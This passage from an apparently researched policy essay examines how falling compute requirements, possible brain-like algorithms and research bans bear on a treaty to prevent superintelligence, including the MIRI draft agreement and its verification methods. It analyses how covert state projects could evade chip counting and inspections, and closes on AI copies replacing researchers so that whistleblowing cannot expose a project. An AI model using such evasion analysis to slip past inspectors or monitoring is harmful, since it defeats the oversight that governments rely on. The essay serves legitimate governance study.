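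The team found one other scale-dependent gain, which came from correcting how developers divide compute between parameters and data. Guidance from 2020 had led developers to make models too large for the amount of text, and the 2022 Chinchilla study corrected this. By 2023 the gain from this correction was 3.7×, and all the improvements that did not depend on scale together gave 2.6×. Multiplied by the gain from the Transformer, these come to roughly 3,360×, or 2.1× a year. The Transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale, which is the natural scale for gains that multiply.

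A small covert project would gain less from such improvements than a large developer. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, methods may have improved by only about 20× in a decade, while hardware improved by 32×. A straight line on logarithmic scales between that point and the 3,360× at 2023 compute has a slope of about 0.36, which means that a run with a hundredth of the compute gets about a fifth of the saving.

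This protects a compute threshold mainly against later improvements. If a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ FLOP with today's methods, a new method could still save a lot of compute at that size. Once the requirement has fallen, the next improvement of the same kind applies to a smaller run and saves less.

Scale dependence also changes how to read the yearly rates. Developers who trained ever larger Transformers needed less and less compute relative to the LSTM, without inventing anything more. In one example from the paper, the efficiency of a series of models grows by 63 percent a year compared with LSTMs but not at all compared with ordinary Transformers. Someone who starts a covert project today already has the Transformer, so only further inventions would reduce the compute the project needs. A rate measured against the methods of 2012 may therefore make the time left look too short.

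The experiments were small, and Epoch AI's essay objects to using them to draw conclusions about training runs up to 100,000 times larger. The result also depends on how well the team tuned its LSTMs, though the two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the total when the team varied the difference between the exponents by 25 percent in either direction. Ho thinks scale dependence explains part of the measured progress, but that better data is the more likely reason capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

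Better data could help a covert project more than a better architecture would. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with the published recipes and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025, in runs of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Newer data reduced the compute needed by 12× and newer recipes by 3.7×, but the two together reduced it by only about 15×, or 1.57× a year. Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection matters most for small models, which have little room for useless material. If so, these gains favor smaller runs, while the Transformer's favor larger ones. A text collection is also easy to copy, and counting chips would not reveal it.

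### New capabilities and old ones

How much a covert project could save also depends on whether someone has already built a model with the target capability. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It split the differences in their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, into the effects of compute, release date, developer and individual model.

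Compute explained 80 to 90 percent of the performance of the best models of their time. Over two and a half years, the compute behind the top-scoring model grew nearly 5,000-fold, while progress shared by all developers was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute. But at a modest score of 15 percent, adjusted for guessing, the compute needed by the smallest qualifying model from a major developer fell by a factor of 50. With smaller developers included, it fell by a factor of nearly 8,000. Even averaged over the whole period, these are declines of almost 5× and about 36× a year.

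The study leaves out reasoning models and relies on outside estimates for the compute of several proprietary ones, but excluding those estimates did not change the main pattern. The pattern means that a covert project meant to surpass every existing model would probably still need a great deal of compute, while one meant only to match a model from two years earlier might need very little. A treaty threshold should therefore last longer if governments agree on it before anyone has trained a dangerous model rather than afterwards.

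Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, is one reason for the difference. Epoch AI's essay cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's abilities for 3 percent of the teacher's training compute. The usual accounting leaves out the teacher's compute, so distillation looks like a huge gain in efficiency. But it cannot produce a capability that no teacher has. If the parties have prevented the first dangerous model, a violator has no teacher to distill one from, so estimates of g that include distilled models are too high. If a dangerous model already exists and a violator can query it or steal a copy, the high estimates may be about right.

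### Why the figures conflict

The last column of the table applies each rate to the same gap of 100.

| Source | What it measured | Improvement per year | Years until a gap of 100 closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Public recipes and data, 2019–2025, in small experiments | 1.57× | 10.2 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Known improvements, 2012–2023, extrapolated to large runs | 2.1× | 6.2 |
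| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Published language models, 2012–2023 | 2.8× | 4.5 |
| *The Price of Progress* | Prices of running open models | 3× | 4.2 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Recent models on a common scale | 6× | 2.6 |
| Epoch AI | Ho's best guess, including post-training | 10× | 2.0 |
| Scher | Cheapest models to reach each level, 2023–2025 | 16× (median) to 60× | 1.7 to 1.1 |

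The experiments give the lowest rates of progress, partly because they leave out several sources of gains. Patel and Han tested neither synthetic data nor post-training, and their runs were too small to show gains that appear only at scale. Gundlach and colleagues stop at 2023, before reasoning models, which by one estimate were equivalent to another tenfold increase in training compute on some tests. In a later essay, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach estimates progress at about 1.6× a year when data and model size are held fixed. Studies of released models include everything developers did, but they also count gains from distillation and tuning to the tests.

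*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three of the better-known figures, which nearly agree: the eight-month halving time, the 3× a year from *The Price of Progress*, and a guess of about 4× by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the first figure is about training, the second is about running finished models, and the third is an informal guess.

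For a covert project trying to match existing models, Scher's method comes closest to measuring what the treaty's parties need to know, though it is also the noisiest. It tracks the least compute anyone has used to reach a fixed level. The lower rates seem more relevant to a project trying to build something more capable than any existing model, though they probably miss some real progress in post-training. A planner who has to choose one number could reasonably start from Ho's 10× and treat the resulting two years as very uncertain. Even at 3×, the parties would have to revise their threshold several times a decade.

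### Whether limits on compute would slow new methods

Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so a treaty that restricts compute might also slow the progress that undermines it. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined this using a list of 36 innovations used to train two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett used the original paper to estimate the total operations in its experiments and the speed of the hardware.

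Many of the experiments were small. The original Transformer paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips, which one H100 could now repeat in a little over a day. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no operations because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, although testing some of them took many chips. A cap at the compute used to train the 2019 model GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would a limit of eight H100s per researcher or company. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues lets owners keep unregistered clusters of almost twice that limit.

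However, among innovations that needed significant compute, the operations used grew by about 2.5× a year. If this continues, the median such innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP, and the median hardware will be equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. A cap at those levels might slow progress by then, and it would still be 10 to 100 times lower than what developers used to train leading models in 2025.

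The estimates could be too low or too high. The original papers leave out failed experiments and later tests to confirm that an idea works in large models, so developing an innovation took more compute than they report. But the researchers had no reason to save compute, and under a cap they would probably run smaller tests and abandon bad ideas sooner. They might also turn to methods that work well with little compute, which would be the most useful to a covert project. The list does not cover post-training or the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

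Gundlach and colleagues are more hopeful about limits on compute. A scale-dependent improvement can look unimpressive in a small test, so researchers without large clusters might overlook it, and they could not get its full benefit if they found it. The two studies are compatible, since a cap probably would not have prevented the invention of the Transformer but could have delayed the discovery of how much better the design becomes at scale. Such a delay would help a treaty only with ideas that nobody has yet tested in a large model. Barnett concludes that compute caps would have to be combined with other measures, such as legal restrictions, to slow the development of new methods substantially.

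## The case that advanced AI will come by another route

The efficiency estimates so far all concern neural networks of the present kind, mostly language models. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that such models will never become superintelligent, but that a different kind of algorithm will, running on hardware a hobbyist could buy. ("Foom" is slang for a sudden jump from unimpressive AI to superintelligence.) This is a minority view, and Byrnes estimates that more than 95 percent of people working on AI safety and governance expect a fairly smooth path from language models to superintelligence. If he is right, inspectors who look for large training runs could miss the development of superintelligence.

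### From the brain to a gaming card

People can found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without anyone stepping in to help, and AI systems could not do this in 2025. Byrnes reasons that since people can do it, some algorithm can. He believes that language models are the wrong class of algorithm for it, and that no extra data, training or surrounding software will change that. *Foom & Doom 1* states this belief without arguing for it.

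The human brain is the main evidence that a better algorithm exists. Byrnes describes the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, as more or less a single learning algorithm that starts out random and runs on about 100 million similar units. The design has to fit in the genome, and evolution changed it fairly little between chimpanzees and humans. Yet people with this one design invented farming, computers and rockets. Byrnes infers that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that researchers have yet to discover.

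Byrnes argues that such a valuable algorithm could still be undiscovered. He grants that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare, but points to useful things that people could have invented much earlier, such as wheels on suitcases. He also cites the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that nobody has proved despite a million-dollar prize, and adds that a proof that is hard to find need not be intricate.

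Byrnes guesses that one consumer gaming card could train human-level AI from scratch, with a thousandth of the compute that developers were using for language models in 2022. GPT-4, trained that year, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so human-level AI would take about 2 × 10²². In practice, Byrnes expects researchers to use about ten H100s and finish a run in a couple of weeks.

Byrnes expects that once the new method does anything impressive, researchers will need between zero and 30 person-years of work, and no more than two calendar years, to reach superintelligence. Byrnes estimates that the same step takes millions of person-years in the *AI 2027* scenario. The difference comes from how the two kinds of system learn. Language models imitate human text, which makes them useful early but, in Byrnes's view, limits them to what people already know. A brain-like system would have to work things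 out for itself, like AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Most of the effort goes into reaching the level of a skilled human, and a little more training then takes the program far beyond it. Byrnes thinks the new paradigm will probably arrive in 5 to 25 years, but has little confidence in either number.

### What inspectors would have left

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep 16 H100s without registering them, so ten would not have to be registered. In the earlier example, a state hides 290 H100s for 100 days, which gives it about 10²⁴ FLOP, or 50 times what the new method would need. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore be useless against such a state as soon as its researchers made the method work.

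Sampling chips would hardly help inspectors find a run on ten chips. Even if all ten were in a directory of ten million, inspectors would have to examine about 2.1 million to have a 90 percent chance of including one of them. For a run on 29,000 chips, they would have to examine about 800.

Byrnes expects tens of thousands of actors around the world to be capable of training superintelligence once the method is public. Byrnes considers it "only marginally helpful" for governments to know where every giant data center is and what code it runs, because the decisive work happens earlier, when researchers test ideas on toy models at little cost and post the papers and code online. Byrnes thinks governments are so unlikely to regulate this research that discussing the possibility is a waste of time, although some treaty proposals do include limits on publication.

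Other warning signs would be faint too. A project that needs few chips can do without large investors and customers, so it might not release a product before reaching superintelligence. Byrnes expects that shortly before that point, the field will look much like probabilistic programming does today, a niche method that most people ignore, though it has some enthusiasts. An intelligence agency would have to identify the right niche among many. Barnett considers a far more efficient paradigm speculative, but says that it, like ordinary progress in methods, would be "almost impossible" to reverse.

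### How much the brain can prove

The brain shows that a physical system can learn what people learn, and from far fewer words than a language model reads. A 12-year-old has heard perhaps a hundred million words, while a leading model trains on tens of trillions of tokens. The amount of conventional computing needed to do the same is less certain. Byrnes's figure rests on opinions about which computations the brain performs, and neuroscientists disagree about that.

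One reply under *Foom & Doom 1* uses a higher figure than Byrnes does, about 3 × 10²³ FLOP for all the computing a brain does in a lifetime. This is still only a 300th of the threshold run, and the reply estimates its 2025 cost at about $200,000. The case for low compute can therefore rest on either figure, but it assumes that only one lifetime of computing counts. Another commenter asks why the estimate should not be closer to the compute of the whole evolutionary process that produced the newborn's brain. The genome is too small to hold much knowledge, which supports Byrnes's view, but even a short set of instructions can take an enormous search to find.

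*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) makes the most detailed case against training on consumer hardware. It argues that people seem to learn from very little data mainly because the usual comparisons are unfair. A teenager who learns to drive in 30 hours has already spent almost two decades learning to see and move. When researchers disguised the objects in a simple video game so that players could no longer recognize them, the time people took to finish rose from under two minutes to over twenty. Some AI methods do learn from little experience, but most of them use more computation for each piece of data, for instance by practicing inside a learned simulation. The brain also has around 150 trillion connections, perhaps 15 times the rumored number of parameters in one of the largest language models.

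The essay concludes that training human-level AI probably takes more than a thousand times the compute of the best consumer card, and so better algorithms are unlikely to make compute governance irrelevant. Byrnes replied in the comments that the low estimate comes mainly from guessing how much computing the brain does, and only slightly from how little data people need. Byrnes also noted that blind and deafblind people are about as intelligent as anyone else, although vision supplies over 99 percent of the data entering a sighted person's brain.

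Even if the essay is right, advanced AI could require only about as much computing power as a thousand gaming cards, or roughly 200 H100s. That would rule out hobbyists, but the state in the example could hide more chips than that. A government could therefore meet the requirement in secret, and so could a moderately rich company.

### Whether a large cluster would get there first

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, objected in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1* that technologies usually work badly before they work well. An early version of a brain-like method might need a thousand times the compute of a human lifetime and still be worth running. With the lifetime figure above, that is 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a run large enough for inspectors to find. Greenblatt expects someone with a big cluster to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence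 on a gaming card. Developers could also make the new method useful sooner by combining it with language models or training it partly by imitation. Greenblatt estimates that AlphaZero would need 30 to 300 times as much compute to go from skilled to strongly superhuman play.

Greenblatt estimated a chance of about 3 percent that a team with fewer than 32 H100-equivalents would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any better-equipped group built powerful AI. The estimate leaves out worlds in which governance keeps other developers from advancing, as a treaty would. A cap on large training runs would stop the big developers from building the crude, compute-intensive version of the new method, which could delay the method considerably. But researchers could still improve it in small experiments until it fitted under the cap, and it might then first succeed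 at a site that nobody was monitoring.

The history of language models gives some support to the view that new methods need big computers. Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest gains in efficiency depended on scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* argues similarly that DeepSeek-V3's most important innovations work best at scale. The model's final training run took less than a tenth of the chip time of Meta's Llama 3.1, but still used 2.8 million chip-hours, or about 1,160 chips for 100 days. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research organization Forethought, treats this pattern as moderate evidence that attempts to limit progress in methods will fail unless governments also limit compute.

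All of this evidence comes from language models, and Byrnes expects a different algorithm to behave differently. *Foom & Doom 1* cites the separate scaling curves of the LSTM and the Transformer to show that a new method can change how performance depends on compute. That is true, but the Transformer's advantage was greatest in large runs, whereas Byrnes predicts that the next change will help most in small ones.

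In July 2026 Byrnes added a reference to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, another Byrnes essay, which bears on how long a new method would need large clusters. Greenblatt is probably right that a method will first matter on large clusters if it becomes efficient only through thousands of person-years of small improvements. But that stage could be short if researchers get close to the best possible efficiency soon after they have the main idea. Byrnes estimates that, apart from a well-tuned Transformer, improvements to the core learning algorithm of language models have increased efficiency by at most a factor of ten since 2018, and takes this as evidence for a short stage. Better data contributed more, but Byrnes does not expect a brain-like system to depend on training data in the same way.

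Byrnes calls this weak evidence and admits to having no experience training language models. The first version of the essay put the factor at three to five, and Byrnes raised it after commenters listed techniques that the estimate had missed. Whatever the right factor is, it concerns how quickly people refine a method they already have, so it provides no evidence that a brain-like method would run on a few chips.

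### What language models have done since 2025

*Foom & Doom 1* predicted that language models would remain research aids, like programming tools and search engines, and would not become autonomous researchers. "I just don't think they'll get that good," Byrnes wrote. They have since become much better than that comparison suggests. Willison (2026) reported that in the summer of 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model solved ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science whose main results had not advanced for at least a decade. Each solution cost less than $2,000.

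On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets computers check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs.

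A language model has helped to solve the problem that Byrnes used as an example. The example still shows that a solution can escape everyone for as long as 167 years. It now gives little support to the idea that such solutions may be simple, because nobody has found a short proof, though one may exist. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages.

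The proof was also a joint effort. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is therefore strong evidence against treating language models as ordinary tools, but weaker evidence that they can run a long research program alone.

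Byrnes had restated the position a few months earlier in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (2026). Byrnes accepts that reinforcement learning makes models much more useful, but argues that most of their ability still comes from imitating text. In the comments, Byrnes gave the example of a problem that takes 20 correct steps. A model that gets each step right 10 percent of the time has a 10⁻²⁰ chance of solving it. If reinforcement learning raises that rate to 95 percent, the chance becomes about 36 percent. The model then seems to have a new ability, although it could already do each step some of the time.

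Byrnes maintains there that people can do a kind of "figuring things out", especially over long periods, that language models cannot do, "not now and not ever". He again offers no defense of this claim and finds it hard to turn into predictions. A more concrete remark in the discussion was that mathematicians with the right background could quickly understand recent AI proofs using concepts they already had. The Riemann proof does not obviously fit that description, though a proof can be extremely long without containing new concepts.

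The company test would be clearer, because Byrnes would be wrong about what language-model systems can do if one founded and ran a billion-dollar business without human help. A model that built up a large new branch of mathematics alone would be nearly as strong evidence against him. The claim about compute would be weaker if brain-like systems became useful on large clusters years before they worked on small ones. But the lack of any impressive brain-like system so far is only weak evidence against his view, because he expects none until two years or less before superintelligence. Greenblatt counts the huge investment in AI as evidence against a sudden arrival, though only by about two to one, because people who expected a sudden arrival had not predicted that investment.

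Language models might also find the new paradigm themselves. In that case, the companies with the most chips to run automated researchers would have an advantage over small groups, and inspectors would have a reason to monitor inference. The evidence that language models could do this is mixed. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found that mathematical discoveries and the discovery of software vulnerabilities had sped up, but found no clear acceleration in the public record of improvements to algorithms. Two of the series METR examined, which track the training of small models, already include contributions from language models. Such series measure the tuning of known methods, so they would probably miss early work on a new method.

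### Whether limits would redirect research

If language models are a dead end, a cap on large training runs could speed up more dangerous research. AI companies devote vast sums and much of the field's talent to language models. Even some people who support limits on data centers worry that a cap would free this money and talent for other approaches that inspectors would find harder to detect. Without a cap, the companies might keep spending until investors lost patience, and the disappointment could make all research on human-level AI unfashionable. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes describes a milder form of the problem, in which researchers who want to replace language models already present their work as the safer choice, and campaigns against language models help them make that case.

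Limits on language models could instead slow work on the alternatives. Language models have drawn so much money into AI that even the small share going to other approaches may be more than those approaches would otherwise receive. Researchers working on the alternatives also use language models to write code and run experiments. Most alternatives would run on the same chips, so a cap would restrict them too until they became as efficient as Byrnes expects. A treaty would also signal that governments do not want superintelligence by any method. The parties could write that purpose into the text and extend the ban when a new method appeared.

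Nobody has measured how funding would respond to a treaty, and the wording would probably matter a lot. If the treaty banned only large training runs, investors could reasonably conclude that small ones were welcome, whereas a ban on superintelligence by any method would also make methods that need little compute a poor investment. The broader ban would do less to discourage a covert state project, because it wouldn't depend on investors, and a government that wanted to cheat would have good reason to fund the research that needs the fewest chips.

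## Banning the research that would change the route

A treaty could try to keep AI development on the known route by banning research that would change it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which a team at MIRI published in November 2025, sets out a detailed plan for such a treaty. The draft's first article forbids superintelligence "by any means". The rest combines limits on training runs with a ban on research that would make those limits useless. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and the halt could last for decades. The team accepts that no government has the political will to sign it yet.

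### The limits on training

The agreement forbids any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. This is a hundredth of the run in the earlier examples, and less than developers used for some strong models of 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10²⁴. The limit is low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model takes, and because methods will probably improve before any agreement takes effect. A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP must report it in advance, let inspectors see the code and data, and get written approval from both the American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs need no permission.

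By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. Governments cannot recall downloaded copies, so the agreement lets people keep using these models but forbids using more than 10²³ FLOP to train any of them further.

Owners must register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and keep it in a monitored facility. Chips in separate machines count as one cluster if fast links join them or if they work on the same job. The threshold is meant to be low enough that an unregistered cluster would take impractically long to reach the forbidden limit.

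How long 16 H100s would take to reach 10²⁴ FLOP depends partly on the precision of the arithmetic. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and roughly twice as many on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise. With 16-bit numbers and 40 percent of top speed, the 16 chips perform 6.3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and need 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or five years. The drafters assume 8-bit numbers and 50 percent of top speed, which gives two years.

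| Limit | Effect | Time on 16 H100s (16-bit, 40%) | Time on 16 H100s (8-bit, 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Developers must report the run and get approval | 18 days | 7 days |
| 10²³ FLOP | No further training of older models beyond this | 6 months | 73 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | No training beyond this | 5 years | 2 years |

The limit on older models looks the weakest, because the owner of a lawful, unregistered cluster could exceed it within six months. This gap is bigger now that reinforcement learning is a standard way to make existing models more capable.

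A state that cheated would use more than one small cluster. The 290 hidden H100s in the earlier example would take 100 days to reach the forbidden limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. One member of the MIRI team guesses that the search for existing chips would miss between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents, though the number should fall as chips wear out. If even 10,000 could work together, they would reach the limit in three days and 10²⁶ FLOP in under ten months. The limits would therefore constrain companies much more than a government that cheats. Against such a government, the agreement depends on keeping the compute needed to train dangerous models high.

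### What researchers would have to stop doing

The drafters assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. Without a ban on research, inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which the drafters consider undesirable even if possible. A steady decline would at least give governments some warning, unlike a sudden drop. By one estimate, the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A method outside deep learning (today's approach, based on large neural networks) might cut it far more, as Byrnes expects.

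The agreement would therefore restrict research on better ways to train general-purpose AI and on training spread over unmonitored sites. It would also restrict work on making AI chips or designing more efficient ones, since a data center that uses less electricity is easier to hide. A technical body would decide which of this research governments must ban and which they only have to monitor. Governments could not fund, host, teach or publish the banned research. The agreement would list many forbidden kinds of help so that it covers, for instance, a company in one country that hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or new materials, would remain legal.

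The earlier formula for how long a threshold lasts, t = ln R ÷ ln g, gives a rough idea of what a ban could achieve. The same member of the MIRI team guesses that methods would improve at about a third of the present rate if the 500 leading researchers stopped work. If that means ln g falls to a third of its present value, every threshold would last three times as long. With a hundredfold gap and present progress of 10× a year, a threshold would last six years instead of two.

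But the ban can only multiply the time that the limits on chips provide. In 100 days, 10,000 hidden H100s could perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so R would be only about 3 if a dangerous model took 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The gap would close in less than six months at the present pace of progress and in about 17 months at a third of that pace. A government that hid 500,000 chips could train the model at once, even with the ban in place.

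### Checking on the researchers

Most of the checking would involve watching people, and the drafters take some comfort from how few there are. They counted 2,708 contributors named in the papers and announcements for six leading models. Allowing for companies that do not publish such lists, they estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers. The most important group probably numbers in the hundreds. David Luan, the head of an Amazon AI laboratory, said in 2025 that fewer than 150 people could be trusted with the compute for a frontier model. Broader definitions give much larger numbers. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and the leading hardware companies employ around a million.

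Each country would have an agency that kept in touch with researchers working near the forbidden subjects. American and Chinese officials would interview these researchers and track where they worked. They could also place auditors inside organizations that used to do AI research. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, imagines OpenAI no longer developing new models and working only on products, with resident auditors to confirm this.

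The agreement also encourages people to report violations. It cancels any confidentiality contract that would prevent a report, forbids retaliation against the person or their family, and requires governments to offer them asylum. This should work best against large projects. Suppose that each member of a secret project has a 5 percent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n members does so is

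1 − 0.95ⁿ

The chance of exposure is 92 percent for a team of 50 but 23 percent for a team of five. A government would choose loyal people and frighten them, so the real chances are probably lower, but a small team would still be less likely to be exposed than a large one.

Intelligence agencies would do much of the remaining verification. If they found something suspicious, a government could request an inspection, and the country concerned would have to open the site within 24 hours. Nobody could empty a large data center in that time, but a few researchers could easily erase their files, even if inspectors searched everyone who left the building. An inspection would also require consensus on an executive council whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own laboratories, though a veto would look suspicious.

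Scher calls verification of the research ban "one of our big question marks" and describes the mixture of methods as a "kitchen sink approach". According to the written agreement, a determined intelligence agency would probably notice a large secret effort with many researchers and chips, but work on an alternative to deep learning might need only a few people and ordinary hardware. The count of researchers could miss those people too, because it starts from people who build language models, and whoever discovers the brain-like algorithm that Byrnes expects may never have worked on one.

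### A list of approved methods

Inspectors could also look for signs of forbidden research in the code of permitted training runs. The technical body would keep a list of approved methods, which would probably start with everything already in common use. Any run above 10²² FLOP could use only methods on the list. If a laboratory secretly invented a better architecture and used it to train a medical model, inspectors would find an unfamiliar method in the code and could ask where it came from. The method's novelty would be evidence that someone had broken the ban, so inspectors would not have to show that it was dangerous.

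The list covers architectures, training algorithms, and ways of selecting or generating data. The ban should be most useful against the scale-dependent gains that Gundlach and colleagues found, because researchers could no longer measure those gains in large runs on monitored chips. A covert project would have to use its hidden chips both to test new methods and to train its final model.

Much research would still fall outside the list. About two-thirds of the 36 innovations in Barnett's earlier study needed less than 10²² FLOP for their published experiments, so their inventors could have worked without showing anyone their code. The list also leaves out techniques that do not change a model's parameters, such as better prompts. A government with enough hidden chips could avoid running its new methods on monitored ones. The technical body could extend the list to smaller runs, but inspectors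 would then have to read the code of many more people, most of them doing nothing wrong.

Inspectors would also have to decide what counts as new. Many advances combine or adjust familiar methods, and a developer could present a real discovery as a minor variation. A strict inspector would block a lot of harmless engineering, while a lenient one would miss some of the improvements the agreement is supposed to stop.

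### Deciding what to forbid

Below 10²² FLOP there is no list, so someone has to define the forbidden research itself. The draft restricts improvements that would "significantly increase" the capabilities of general-purpose AI or "dramatically reduce" the compute it needs. Researchers often cannot tell in advance whether their work will do either. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, tested it mainly on translation. A regulator at the time would have had little reason to object, because translation is the kind of specific application the agreement encourages.

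Members of the MIRI team have acknowledged that they do not yet have a good, specific definition of restricted research or a settled way to verify the ban. For now, the draft leaves the definition to a division of the technical body, which could revise it as circumstances changed. In an emergency, the body's director could change it immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China would both have to agree. This flexibility is useful in a fast-moving field, but governments would sign without knowing exactly what they had promised, and each might suspect the other of using revisions to stop research in which it was behind.

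One outside reader of the draft proposed more concrete tests. Researchers might have to name a narrow task, or show that their system stops working when they remove its specialized knowledge. Regulators might instead ban any system that works well when someone copies it into another field. This last test would have caught the Transformer, but only after someone had tried it on other tasks, when the discovery would already have been public. The same reader worried that a committee under heavy pressure to permit more could easily draw a boundary that only looked effective.

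The drafters point out that if governments banned only machine learning, researchers might develop methods outside the legal definition and race ahead with those. The agreement therefore leaves room to add brain-inspired AI, programs built from handwritten rules, and even connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring. If advanced AI might come from any of these, a ban broad enough to prevent it would reach well into neuroscience and ordinary computer science. The legality of restricting research is also in doubt. Scher notes that the main American cases on secrecy for private research, which concerned nuclear weapons and cryptography, ended before they reached the Supreme Court.

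Governments could avoid some of these problems by first restricting funding and publication. The drafters expect most researchers to want legal, paid work, so a field without grants, jobs or journals would lose most of them. Scher gives the example of the US government, which in 2014 stopped funding experiments that could make viruses more dangerous but did not forbid them. Such a policy can tolerate a vague boundary because a mistake means someone loses a grant rather than their freedom. It would not stop a secret government program, which has its own money and does not need to publish.

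### Whether light rules could be enough

In 2026 Adam Scholl began an online debate about how intrusive such limits would have to be. Scholl thought it was probably possible in principle to train superintelligence on a laptop. Even so, Scholl thought controls about as intrusive as International Atomic Energy Agency inspections, such as bans on AI data centers or powerful chips, might delay superintelligence by years or even a couple of decades. But Scholl expected that governments would have to screen what people ran on their own computers to prevent it for centuries.

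One participant replied that governments could stop research on more efficient chips and methods long before a laptop was enough to build advanced AI, which might postpone the danger for more than a century. Governments could also require expensive AI chips to run only code that an authority had approved, as iPhones and game consoles run only approved software. The participant was about 85 percent confident that ending large industrial investment would be enough, because independent researchers would not succeed any time soon.

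Tarleton objected that a rule about code would restrict far more people than nuclear rules, which mainly affect those who operate reactors or handle uranium. The limits on phones and consoles are not legal requirements, and anyone who dislikes them can buy an unrestricted computer. Tarleton then accepted that the rule might be no more intrusive than nuclear controls if ordinary processors stayed unrestricted and only a few chipmakers had to comply. Tarleton also agreed that a strong social stigma against the research would reduce the need for enforcement.

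The nuclear comparison caused some disagreement. Another participant pointed out that physicists may freely study new kinds of laser and publish their findings, even though one of those lasers might someday make it cheap to enrich uranium. Officials would step in only when someone tried to build an enrichment system. *A Glimpse of the SILEX Uranium Enrichment Process*, a note from the Federation of American Scientists, describes one such case, in which the US government classified a laser process that Australian scientists had developed privately, but only once its use was obvious.

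A similar policy for AI would block a paper reporting that a new method halved the cost of training, but not the theory behind the method. If the next advance came from theory, governments might get less warning than they do now, because the ban would suppress the impressive demonstrations and commercial products that alert them to progress.

Much of the dispute depends on whether researchers need large experiments to discover a method that runs on small computers. Tarleton distinguishes the two cases. If researchers do need such experiments, governments could prevent the discovery by controlling large clusters and industrial laboratories, and fairly light rules might work for a long time. If they don't, governments would have to control what individuals study and discuss. Tarleton thinks theory alone could plausibly lead to a much more efficient method, though perhaps not one that runs on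 a single laptop.

The history of language models suggests that large experiments are necessary, but it is weak evidence about a different kind of algorithm. Light rules therefore seem a reasonable way to gain some years, but they look much less reliable for the decades that the MIRI drafters may want.

### When AI does the research

These checks all depend on the researchers being human. Once AI systems can automate AI research, a covert project could replace most of its staff with copies of a model. The copies would have no previous employer to notice their absence and would not give interviews. In the earlier example, replacing 45 people in a team of 50 would cut the chance of a report from 92 to 23 percent.

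Inspectors would have to detect whether anyone was using a capable model to improve AI, which Scher considers a much harder problem than tracking people. The agreement lets owners run existing models because, in August 2025, its drafters saw no clear sign that those models could substantially help create superintelligence. A project would not need many chips to run them. If one copy of a model takes eight H100s, the 290 hidden chips could run 36 copies, each of which might work on several problems at once. But the same chips would also have to run the experiments, so limits on compute would slow research by AI models as well as by people.

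The usual signs of a secret project could become fainter long before AI can do research alone. If a few experts choose the ideas and models write the code and run the experiments, a small team can do work that once took a large one.

Barnett describes two ways to respond. Inspectors could look for forbidden work, such as AI research, among the jobs running on chips, or they could confirm that the chips run only approved models that are too weak to be dangerous. Approving models would spare inspectors from judging each job, but governments would first have to agree which models were weak enough. Either way, inspectors would have to monitor every cluster that could run a dangerous model, including many too small to train one.

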